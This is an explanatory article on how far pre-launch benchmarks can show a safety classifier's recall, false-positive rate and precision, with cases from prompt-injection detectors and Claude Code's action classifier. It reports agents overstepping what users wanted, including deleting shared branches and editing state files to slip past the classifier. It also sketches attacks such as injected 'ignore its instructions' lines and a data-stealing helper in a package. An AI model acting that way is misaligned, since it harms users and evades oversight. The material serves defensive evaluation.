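# What Pre-Deployment Benchmarks Can Establish About AI Safety Classifiers

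## What the error rates of a safety classifier mean

An AI safety classifier is a model that labels a request, an output, an agent's action or a whole agent session as harmful or acceptable, so that the system around it can block the item, flag it or send it to a person. Developers put classifiers around large language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every misuse. Users write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training, and outsiders plant instructions in web pages and files that the model will later read. A classifier labels some harmful items as acceptable and some harmless ones as harmful. Before launch, developers can count these errors only on test sets, because no real user has used the system yet.

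An input classifier reads material before the model does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. This classifier, a probe, scans fetched web pages and command output for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to redirect an AI system from its user's task. If a page contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and run a downloaded script, the probe attaches a warning to the page. An output classifier reads what the model has written. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested classifiers and language-model judges on responses that contained covert manipulation. In one example, a cooking assistant recommends a particular brand of appliance without disclosing the sponsor.

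Other classifiers check what an agent does. An action classifier examines a command before it runs. For example, if a programmer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches and the agent prepares to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier blocks the command because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. A trace classifier reviews an agent's full history of actions. When Claude Code delegates part of a task to a second agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's history before the results come back, in case a prompt injection took that agent over partway through.

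Before launch, a team has a collection of examples. For the action classifier, Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. Many teams have less and must rely on public datasets and machine-written paraphrases. None of these examples are production traffic, which is what real users and their agents send through the system after launch. The team therefore does not know what share of that traffic will be harmful, what the harmless remainder will look like, or how attackers will respond to the defence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the action classifier runs by default in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and those customers' work may not resemble that of Anthropic's staff.

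### Four outcomes, and the rates built on them

A yes/no decision about an item has four possible outcomes. If the item is harmful, flagging it is a true positive and passing it is a false negative, or miss. If the item is harmless, flagging it is a false positive, or false alarm, and passing it is a true negative.

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, which equals one minus the miss rate. Security papers also call it the true-positive rate or the detection rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Recall depends only on the harmful items and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so adding a million harmless items to a test set does not change recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, so its denominator counts flagged items of both kinds. Prevalence is the share of all items in a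 stream that are harmful, whether or not the classifier flags them.

Most classifiers produce a score and flag any item that scores at or above a chosen threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) follow a common procedure for setting it. They run the detector on harmless prompts and, for a false-positive budget of 5%, place the threshold so that only the top 5% of those scores exceed it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also stops more harmless ones. Claude Code's action classifier makes this tradeoff in two stages. The first stage, a fast filter instructed to err toward blocking, missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of the employees' ordinary calls. The second, slower stage re-examines only what the first flagged. With both stages, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%, while the miss rate on the overeager actions rose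 to 17%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a classifier's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on how common harmful items are, but a deployed system needs a threshold to decide whether to allow or block each item. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking quality and the quality of deployment decisions as separate.

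A high AUROC does not show that a classifier will have high recall at the threshold a product will use. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a jailbreak detector that works from the internal activations of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, against a family of attacks that append an adversarial suffix to the request. The detector's AUROC was 0.942, but its recall was 11.4% at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive budget. Most of the attacks scored in a narrow band just below that threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them, while raising the measured false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

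All of these rates also depend on what counts as one item, which could be a message, an action, a session, an account or a group of agents. Anthropic counts a chain of joined commands as a single action. The choice changes the rates considerably. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session in which the classifier checks 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Two published false-positive rates are directly comparable only if both count the same thing.

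### From error rates to precision

Recall measures how often a classifier flags items already known to be harmful. A person who receives a flag needs to know how likely the flagged item is to be harmful. Bayes' rule relates this probability to recall.

Take a stream of N items. The harmful ones number N × prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction of them equal to its recall. The harmless ones number N × (1 − prevalence), and the classifier flags a fraction equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

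precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The formula becomes easier to use in odds. The odds that a flag is correct are precision divided by one minus precision, and the odds of harm in the stream are prevalence divided by one minus prevalence. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives

odds that a flag is correct = odds of harm in the stream × (recall / false-positive rate)

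The last factor, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio, is the only one that depends on the classifier. A ratio of 1 means that a flag carries no information. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a text classifier from the company deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Its ratio is about 1.2, so a flag hardly changes the odds that a prompt is an attack, which a reader could not tell from the recall figure alone.

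When recall is already high, working on false positives can improve the ratio of recall to false-positive rate much more than working on missed detections. Raising recall from 0.9 to 1 increases the ratio by a ninth, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% at the same recall increases it tenfold. In Claude Code, the second stage raised the ratio for overeager actions from about 11 to a little over 200, even though recall fell.

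### One detector, three precisions

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides figures we can use in the formula. It is a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, which check each prompt before it reaches a language model and either block it or forward it. Its main corpus has 35,000 prompts. The injections come from three public datasets, with machine-written variants added for the two rarest types of attack. Most of the harmless prompts are GPT-4o-mini paraphrases of entries in four public instruction and conversation corpora. Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a source example in the same partition, so that a detector could not score well by training on near-copies of test items. They then froze the files and published checksums.

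The held-out test split contains 3,918 prompts, of which 2,070 are injections. Beside it stand five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or otherwise resemble attacks
- 2,000 prompts from medicine, law, finance and code, half of them injections
- 1,998 prompts with altered formatting, such as a JSON wrapper
- 405 injections with disguised characters
- 2,297 prompts, mostly from the test split, balanced across types of attack

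The whole benchmark is in English and single-turn, and its attacker does not adapt to the detector.

The strongest of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.988 on the test split. They also calculated what its precision would be at the same threshold in streams with fewer injections. The table compares their results with those from the odds formula, using a ratio of 75.

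| Harmless items to injections | Odds of harm | Odds that a flag is correct, at a ratio of 75 | Precision from those odds | Precision in Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 0.111 | 8.33 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.0101 | 0.758 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.00100 | 0.0751 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

A single ratio reproduces all three figures, and the detector is the same in every row. A second detector in the benchmark, built on the smaller DistilBERT, has precisions of 0.813, 0.284 and 0.038, which a ratio near 39 reproduces.

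Counts may make the last row easier to follow. A recall of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 1.3%, close to the DeBERTa detector's results on ordinary test items, give the ratio of 75. With 999 harmless prompts for every injection, 100,000 prompts include 100 injections. The detector flags 98 of them, along with about 1,300 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so about 7% of its roughly 1,400 flags are correct. For half its flags to be correct, the detector would need a ratio of 999, which at the same recall means a false-positive rate just under 0.1%.

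The detector's high precision on the test split would not hold where injections are rare, because more than half of the split is injections. The odds of harm in the split are about 1.1, so a likelihood ratio of 75 gives a precision near 0.99. F1 has the same problem because it is calculated from precision and recall. With 999 benign inputs for every injection and the same error rates, the detector's F1 would be about 0.13.

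Shire and Kim call 999 to 1 a realistic rate, but this is an assumption, because PIDS-Bench contains no deployment traffic. Injections may be much rarer or more common in some products. Recall and the false-positive rate are also estimates from finite samples, which makes precision uncertain too.

A detector with 7% precision can still be useful if a second check follows, because attacks are about seventy times more common among the items it flags than in the stream they came from. Its flags alone are a poor basis for suspending accounts. In Claude Code, a false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. False positives are a bigger problem for an auditor who must read every flagged response. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between precision and prevalence dominates auditing for covert manipulation unless false-positive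 rates are vanishingly small. The same trade-off applies to detectors that read agent traces wherever attacks on agents are rare.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

The same problem arises in software that watches system logs for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is when judging the result. Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two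 intrusions, each touching ten records, so prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, precision is only 66% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and around 2% at 1 in 1,000. Recall matters far less, since reducing it to 0.7 at the lower false-alarm rate takes precision from 66% to about 58%. Axelsson described the input figures as assumptions and expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* later proposed policies of waiting before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms defeats the purpose.

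### What belongs to the classifier and what belongs to the stream

A classifier's recall and false-positive rate depend on the kind of item it is tested on. In PIDS-Bench, the DeBERTa detector flags 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of harmless prompts about security and related topics, which Shire and Kim drew from public corpora. The DistilBERT detector's recall is at least 99% on injections in medical, legal and financial wording but 43.5% on those worded like computer code.

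A classifier's precision depends on how common harm is in the traffic it screens and on what the harmless traffic consists of. Suppose a tenth of a service's harmless prompts concerned security and the rest resembled the ordinary test items. The DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate over that mixture would be about 4.3%, and the ratio of its recall to its false-positive rate would drop from around 75 to 23. If there were still 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one, its precision would fall from 0.43 to 0.19. Before launch, a team can measure recall and the false-positive rate on each kind of item it collects. Estimating precision also requires the prevalence of harm and the mixture of items in the stream, which the team has to assume until real traffic arrives.

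## Sorting safety claims by the evidence they need

The first task in an evaluation is to write down the claims about the classifier that the launch decision depends on. Many are too broad to test as written. "The classifier protects users from prompt injection" could mean that it flags the injections in a public dataset, that it flags more of them than the previous version did, or that attackers will fail against it next year. A team could test the claim about the dataset in an afternoon, but it could not test the claim about next year's attackers before launch.

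The table lists twelve typical claims and what someone would have to observe for each to be true. The figures are invented.

| Evidence that settles the claim | Claim | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The classifier adds less than 200 milliseconds to a request | Response times on the launch hardware under the expected load |
| Offline test | The new version catches everything the old one caught on a fixed set | Both versions' decisions on each item |
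| Offline test | The classifier catches a known attack | Its decision on that attack, over several runs if its output varies |
| Offline test | Classifier A catches more than classifier B on the same items | Both classifiers' decisions on each item |
| Test on a named population | Recall is at least 90% on a stated kind of attack | Decisions on a random sample of those attacks, with correct labels |
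| Test on a named population | The false-positive rate is below 1% on a stated kind of harmless item | Decisions on a random sample of those items, with correct labels |
| Test plus an assumption about traffic | The classifier will raise fewer than 500 flags a day | The volume, prevalence and mixture of the traffic |
| Test plus an assumption about traffic | At least half of the flags will be correct | The prevalence and mixture of the traffic |
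| Real use | One request in 1,000 is harmful | Correct labels on a random sample of production traffic |
| Real use | Users will rephrase a wrongly blocked request and carry on | What users do after a false block |
| Real use | Attackers will not find a way around the classifier within a year | What attackers try once they have met it |
| Real use | Recall will stay high on attacks that nobody has yet devised | Attacks that do not exist before launch |

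The offline claims are narrow, but another team with the same files can repeat the test. They require a record of each decision, because totals hide regressions. In 2026 Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's action classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then revised the classifier. Anthropic reported that, on attacks Apollo had held back, the revised version caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The overall miss rate fell, so the total alone would not have revealed the new misses.

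A team can also turn a forecast into a claim it can establish before deployment by stating what traffic it assumes. For example, instead of forecasting that about 7% of flags will be correct, it can calculate from measured rates that this will be true if one prompt in 1,000 is an injection and the rest resemble its harmless test prompts. Readers who expect different traffic can redo the calculation. The remaining uncertainty is whether real traffic will fit these assumptions, and traffic from an earlier product may provide some evidence about that.

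The claims in the last four rows need evidence gathered after launch, and even that evidence does not settle all of them. Recall, for example, remains hard to measure because nobody examines most of what the classifier passes.

### Recall belongs to a named population

Claude Code's action classifier shows how much a miss rate can depend on the test set. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on its 52 overeager actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's aim was clear in each, but the prompt left open which resources the agent should touch, how far the damage could spread or how risky the step was. The 128 prompts covered four kinds of server and deployment work and led to 253 actions that changed something. The system missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).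 Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the different workload.

Some of these misses were actions the classifier never examined. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, and 36.8% of the actions were edits of this kind. When the usual command-line tool for a cleanup task was unavailable, agents edited the underlying state files to get the same effect, and the miss rate on cleanup tasks reached 92.9%. A test that feeds actions straight to the classifier can therefore support the claim that the classifier catches dangerous actions, but not that the whole system does.

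Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. Its recall was about 0.93 times its false-positive rate, compared with a little over 200 times on Anthropic's own data. A flag on this workload was therefore no evidence that an action was dangerous.

Other tests of the classifier gave miss rates of 7% on Apollo's synthetic attacks and 11% on a set of plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic revised the classifier during this period, which may explain part of the variation. But the test items also differ greatly, and Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". Anyone reporting a recall figure should also state what kind of attack the items are, how the team found or made them, and what counts as one item.

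### One failure against many passes

Some safety claims allow no exceptions, such as the claim that no single trick will get past a classifier on every forbidden question. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, calls this an inherent asymmetry in computer security, because an observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure.

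Anthropic's test of prototype classifiers illustrates the asymmetry. The classifiers were meant to block scientific knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break the prototype. Each received ten forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. One such attack would have refuted the claim that the system stops every universal jailbreak, but 3,000 hours without one would not have proved it, since the next participant might have tried something new.

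The Decoder reported in February 2025 that the developers accepted that the system might not stop every universal jailbreak and that new methods could emerge. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later gave a comparative result, a jailbreak success rate of 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. It also said the classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, which means they did not prevent all of them.

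The same caution applies to a perfect score. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, and according to Anthropic none of the 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so the test did not search for weaknesses in auto mode. The result also shows little about how much the classifier contributed, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even when the newer models ran without it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked on his blog for more independent confirmation and proposed another attack. A third-party package could instruct the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a malicious helper program that steals the user's data. The 720 failed attempts do not show whether auto mode would stop this attack.

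The asymmetry is weaker for claims about rates. A single miss does not refute "recall is at least 95%", which allows for one miss in twenty. Refuting it takes enough misses to make 95% implausible, and a long run of passes on randomly chosen items supports it by an amount that statistics can bound. But if a team advertises that its classifier "stops" an attack, a user who finds one miss can refute the claim. A team should therefore decide which kind of claim it is making before it tests.

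Herley also concludes that claims that a measure is necessary for security are unfalsifiable. Refuting "this product would be unsafe without the classifier" would require showing that the product is safe without it, which no observation can show. A team can instead measure how many attacks succeed with and without the classifier. Anthropic found that 86% succeeded without its classifier and 4.4% with it.

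*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. For a classifier, this means that when someone finds a successful attack, the team narrows or withdraws the claim it refuted, repairs the classifier, and adds the attack to a fixed set of offline tests that every later version must pass. Similar attacks may still succeed.

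### Two streams that fit the same test results

A classifier's precision can differ widely between two traffic streams, even when both are consistent with every test a team has run. Suppose a coding service expects 100,000 agent actions a day. In offline tests, its classifier had 90% recall on an attack set and a 1% false-positive rate on a harmless set. Of the day's actions, 99,000 resemble the test items, and 100 of those are harmful. The other 1,000 copy a project folder to an outside storage address. Neither test set contained anything like them, and the classifier flags them all.

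The addresses in the backup stream belong to the users' own employers, while those in the theft stream belong to attackers who planted the instruction in files that the agents read.

| | Backup stream | Theft stream |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1,100 |
| Flags | 2,079 | 2,079 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,090 |
| Precision | 4% | 52% |
| Recall | 90% | 99% |

The two streams have the same offline results, action texts and number of flags. Even with a day of live traffic, no one could tell them apart without finding out who owned the addresses.

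If the classifier let the 1,000 copying actions through instead, each stream would produce 1,079 flags with a precision of about 8%. Recall would be 90% in the backup stream and 8% in the theft stream. The team couldn't tell the streams apart from the flags, because the classifier would have let through all the extra harmful actions in the theft stream.

More context can separate some of these cases. Anthropic notes that the same upload of code can be routine or a leak depending on its destination, and its classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. With that information, many of the actions in the two streams would no longer look alike. But a team can only supply context for distinctions it has thought of, and the example still applies to any kind of item the team has not considered.

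### What the formal results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves general versions of this point for a learner that has labelled examples from one source and only unlabelled examples from the place where its predictions will count. One construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. Every labelled example lies on an odd-numbered point and has the label 0. The new examples all lie on even-numbered points, whose labels are either all 0 or all 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

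The construction satisfies covariate shift, a common assumption that an item has the same chance of each label wherever it appears. The assumption does not help here because no point appears in both sets. The odd and even points lie close together and look almost alike to a simple learner, but this does not help either. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift and similar unlabelled data are not enough to guarantee success without labelled examples from the new source.

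Their theorems concern learning a new predictor, whereas a team about to launch has a finished classifier and wants to know its accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this second problem is in general no easier. An evaluator may know the labelled test distribution perfectly and know exactly which unlabelled items will arrive in use. The evaluator still cannot determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without further assumptions that fix how likely each arriving item is to have each label.

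Suppose two ways of labelling the new items are both consistent with what the evaluator knows, and wherever they disagree, a classifier predicts the label that is less likely under the first than under the second. Its error rate is then higher under the first. The evaluator's knowledge is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it can give the correct error rate for both. Before launch, a team knows less than this, because it has not seen even the unlabelled traffic.

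Garg and colleagues also show that two standard assumptions can give different answers from the same data. A simplified version of their example uses a test set of 1,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless items. The classifier flags 800 of the harmful items and 200 of the harmless ones. In traffic, it flags 170 of every 1,000 items. The team wants to work out, from the classifier's decisions alone, how many of those 170 flags are correct.

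- Under covariate shift, a flagged item is as likely to be harmful in traffic as it was in the test set. That likelihood was 80%, so 136 of the flags are correct.
- Under label shift, harmful items in traffic resemble the harmful test items, harmless ones resemble the harmless test items, and only their proportions change. Recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10%. The flags then imply 100 harmful items in every 1,000, because 80 correct flags and 90 false ones make 170. Precision is 47%.

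Shire and Kim's precision figures for streams with few injections assume label shift. That assumption is reasonable if only the frequency of attacks changes, but not if the mix of harmless traffic changes too.

These are worst-case results, and estimation often works better in practice. Garg and colleagues also developed a method that predicts accuracy from a model's confidence on unlabelled items. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across several image and text datasets. They note that it follows from their theorem that the method must fail on some kinds of shift. The method also needs unlabelled items from the new source.

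Researchers also disagree about how discouraging the learning theory is. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the range of possible items grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two sources relate. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that readers have overstated a hardness result from Ben-David's work, which shows only that some adaptation problems are not efficiently learnable. On either view, a team deciding whether to launch a classifier has to explain why its traffic should be one of the easier cases.

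Random testing can miss failures that are rare in the test data but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint (Srivastava, 2026), gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. Its mathematics also applies to classifiers. Suppose a classifier fails only on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test items but 1 in 10 requests after launch. A team that tests 10,000 random items has about a 90% chance of seeing none of these requests, and would then measure a failure rate of zero when the rate in use will be 10%. The team would need about 300,000 items for a 95% chance of including even one. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, no better use of the same random sample removes the problem. A team that already suspects the weakness can write such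 requests and test the classifier on them.

### A comparative claim: 1,053 dangerous commands

Comparisons need fewer assumptions than forecasts, which makes them attractive evidence for a launch. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison to support making auto mode the default, claiming that its classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do when Claude Code asks them to approve each action.

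A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. The testers blocked 143, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

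| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both sides judged the same commands, so the classifier cannot have done better by receiving easier ones. They disagreed on 806 commands, of which the classifier blocked 800 and the other side blocked 6. If the two were equally good at blocking these commands, the disagreements should have split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

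The pairing also shows that the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. The totals alone were consistent with the testers catching all 116. For commands and reviewers like these, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

It is less clear how far the result applies outside the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The first effect would lower their block rate and the second would raise it, and the study cannot measure either. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so their average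 of 13.6% depends on how long the sessions lasted. The classifier's 89% is far above even the testers' early rate, so it leads whatever the session length.

The claim is also limited to clearly dangerous commands, because the study tested no others. The results from ambiguous tasks suggest that the classifier does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the 1,053 requests contained. If the vendor reused a small set, the classifier faced few distinct problems, and its 89% is less certain than the number of testers suggests.

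The study also did not compare false positives, so a rule that blocked every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks. That figure alone does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The sessions came from real projects rather than an artificial setting, but auto mode was not yet the default, so the two groups of users may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. The percentages also describe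 only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm. Because the real sessions and the controlled study have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it more credible that auto mode is safer than routinely clicking to approve. Neither measures the classifier's recall in ordinary use.

### The objection that every test is conditional

A sceptic could object that the sorting is meaningless because every claim in the table depends on assumptions. A latency test depends on the launch servers behaving like the test servers, and a comparison of two classifiers on fixed items depends on those items being labelled correctly. If all evidence is conditional, offline tests and forecasts seem to differ only in degree.

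The difference is one of degree, but it matters to a launch decision because a team can check some assumptions before launch and not others. It can measure latency on the launch servers, confirm with a checksum that two classifiers received the same files, and ask a second person to label a sample of the items again. For recall on a stated kind of attack, it can examine how the items were drawn and whether near-copies inflate the count. An assumption about prevalence is harder to check, since data from an earlier product may reflect different users. The team has almost nothing to inspect for the assumption that attackers will not adapt, because those attackers have not yet encountered the classifier. Hired attackers can show that adaptation is possible, but their failure would not show that others will fail.

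Ben-David and colleagues apply a similar standard to assumptions in learning theory. They consider an assumption useful if mathematicians can state it precisely and use it to prove guarantees, and if an expert in the field could judge it for the task at hand. "The traffic satisfies label shift" is precise, but a security engineer cannot easily judge it in that form. The engineer could more easily check "Our harmless test prompts include the kinds of work that customers will bring" against a list of customers.

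Where a claim belongs in the table therefore depends on the data a team has as well as on the claim's wording. A company that adds a classifier to a chatbot with a million existing users can run it over past conversations and count the flags, so its forecast of flags per day needs only the assumption that next month will resemble last month. A company launching its first product has to assume what all of its users' conversations will look like. The two companies could publish the same forecast with very different support, and readers can see the difference only if each company states its assumption and how it checked it.

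## Building a stand-in for ordinary traffic

To estimate a false-positive rate before launch, a team needs harmless items that resemble what its users will send. It has no production traffic yet, so it builds a substitute test set, called a proxy corpus, from other sources. Every source leaves out some future users. The table lists the sources from closest to real use to furthest from it.

| Source of harmless items | Who is missing | Usual effect on the measured false-positive rate |
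|---|---|---|
| Traffic from an earlier product | New kinds of customer, and users whose data the company may not use | Too low if the newcomers do more specialised work |
| Employees' own use | Beginners, other professions, speakers of other languages | Too low, because developers tune the classifier on work like their own |
| Public chat logs | People using AI at work, and people who would not let anyone publish their chats | Too high if harmful chats remain in the log, too low for specialised work |
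| Generated conversations | Everyone, since no user wrote them | Too low, because the text is short, clear and tidy |
| Hard negatives (harmless items that resemble harmful ones) | Nearly all ordinary users | Too high |

### One pair of classifiers, four rates

The choice of source can change the result by a factor of more than fifty. In January 2025 Anthropic published results for an input classifier and an output classifier that it had trained to block information about chemical weapons. It ran the same pair on chemistry questions from two academic tests, MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GPQA, a harder set written at graduate level. It also ran them on chemistry conversations from the public chat log that *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes, and on a sample of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service.

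| Material | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points |
| MMLU chemistry questions | False-positive rate | 1.50% |
| 1,000 WildChat chemistry conversations | Blocks in addition to the model's own refusals | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | False-positive rate | 26.05% |

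The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, though people sometimes quote it as a refusal rate. Anthropic drew the 5,000 conversations at random from Free and Pro users, and the increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals. This count excludes classifier blocks on conversations the model would have refused anyway, so the classifiers may have flagged more than 0.38% of the sample. The increase is the right measure for users who only want an answer, but a team that plans to review or suspend accounts based on a flag needs the full flag rate. Some of the 19 may have been correct blocks, although requests about chemical weapons are presumably very rare in a random sample of this size.

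The sample also left out business customers and developers who use the model through its programming interface. If laboratories and chemical companies mostly use those routes, the sample contains few of the users the classifiers are most likely to block by mistake. A rough calculation supports this. If the classifiers blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions on Claude.ai too, such questions could make up at most about 1.5% of the sample, because a larger share would have pushed the increase above 0.38 points. If they made up a tenth of another product's traffic, and the rest resembled Claude.ai's, the classifiers would block about 2.9% of that traffic.

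GPQA probably overstates the problem for working chemists, who do not usually type exam questions. The WildChat conversations are closer to what people ask, but Anthropic used only those that a model rated at least 99% likely to be about chemistry, which favours the obvious cases. Anthropic had also used WildChat to set the classifiers' thresholds, looking for those that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 points of false positives on WildChat's longer conversations. The limits were looser for WildChat's single messages and for a benchmark of over-refusal. The classifiers' WildChat results are therefore likely to be somewhat favourable.

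The false-positive rate also depends on how much the classifier is supposed to block. When Anthropic used the same improved method with a policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The bug bounty prototype, which Anthropic had tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of that traffic. Anthropic found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on both sets of academic questions at a fixed level of robustness, so it attributes the high false-positive rate on GPQA mainly to the classifiers' limited capability in chemistry.

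### Earlier products and employees

A company that already runs a similar product has the best source of ordinary traffic, but it can rarely use all of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and traffic from employees, business accounts and developers. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with an attached file. The paper describes its estimates as representative of this filtered traffic.

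Each exclusion could affect a false-positive rate. People who choose a temporary chat may be asking about an illness or a legal problem, and a classifier could easily flag these harmless messages. Attached files may contain contracts, security logs or code, and a team that tests only on typed messages won't learn how its classifier handles them.

Old traffic also lacks requests that users didn't make because of what the earlier version couldn't do or refused to do. If it could not run code, users had no reason to ask it to delete a directory. If it often refused questions about medicines, people with such questions may have gone elsewhere. These requests will appear only when the new version can handle them.

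Employees can supply realistic use before a product has any customers, as they did for the tests of Claude Code's action classifier. But they know the product well, write to it the way its developers expect, and work in code that the company trusts. The classifier's developers have often seen similar work while tuning it. All of this tends to lower the measured false-positive rate. A company with many security researchers on its staff could instead measure a higher rate, because their ordinary work resembles attacks.

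Whether employees are a biased sample depends on who will use the system. Williams and colleagues removed employees from their forecasts about ChatGPT. But they used about 120,000 employee sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study the risks of deploying models inside the company, where employees were the right population to sample.

### Public chat logs

A team without any traffic of its own can download public chat datasets. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million real conversations, and the two groups of users had different reasons for using a chatbot.

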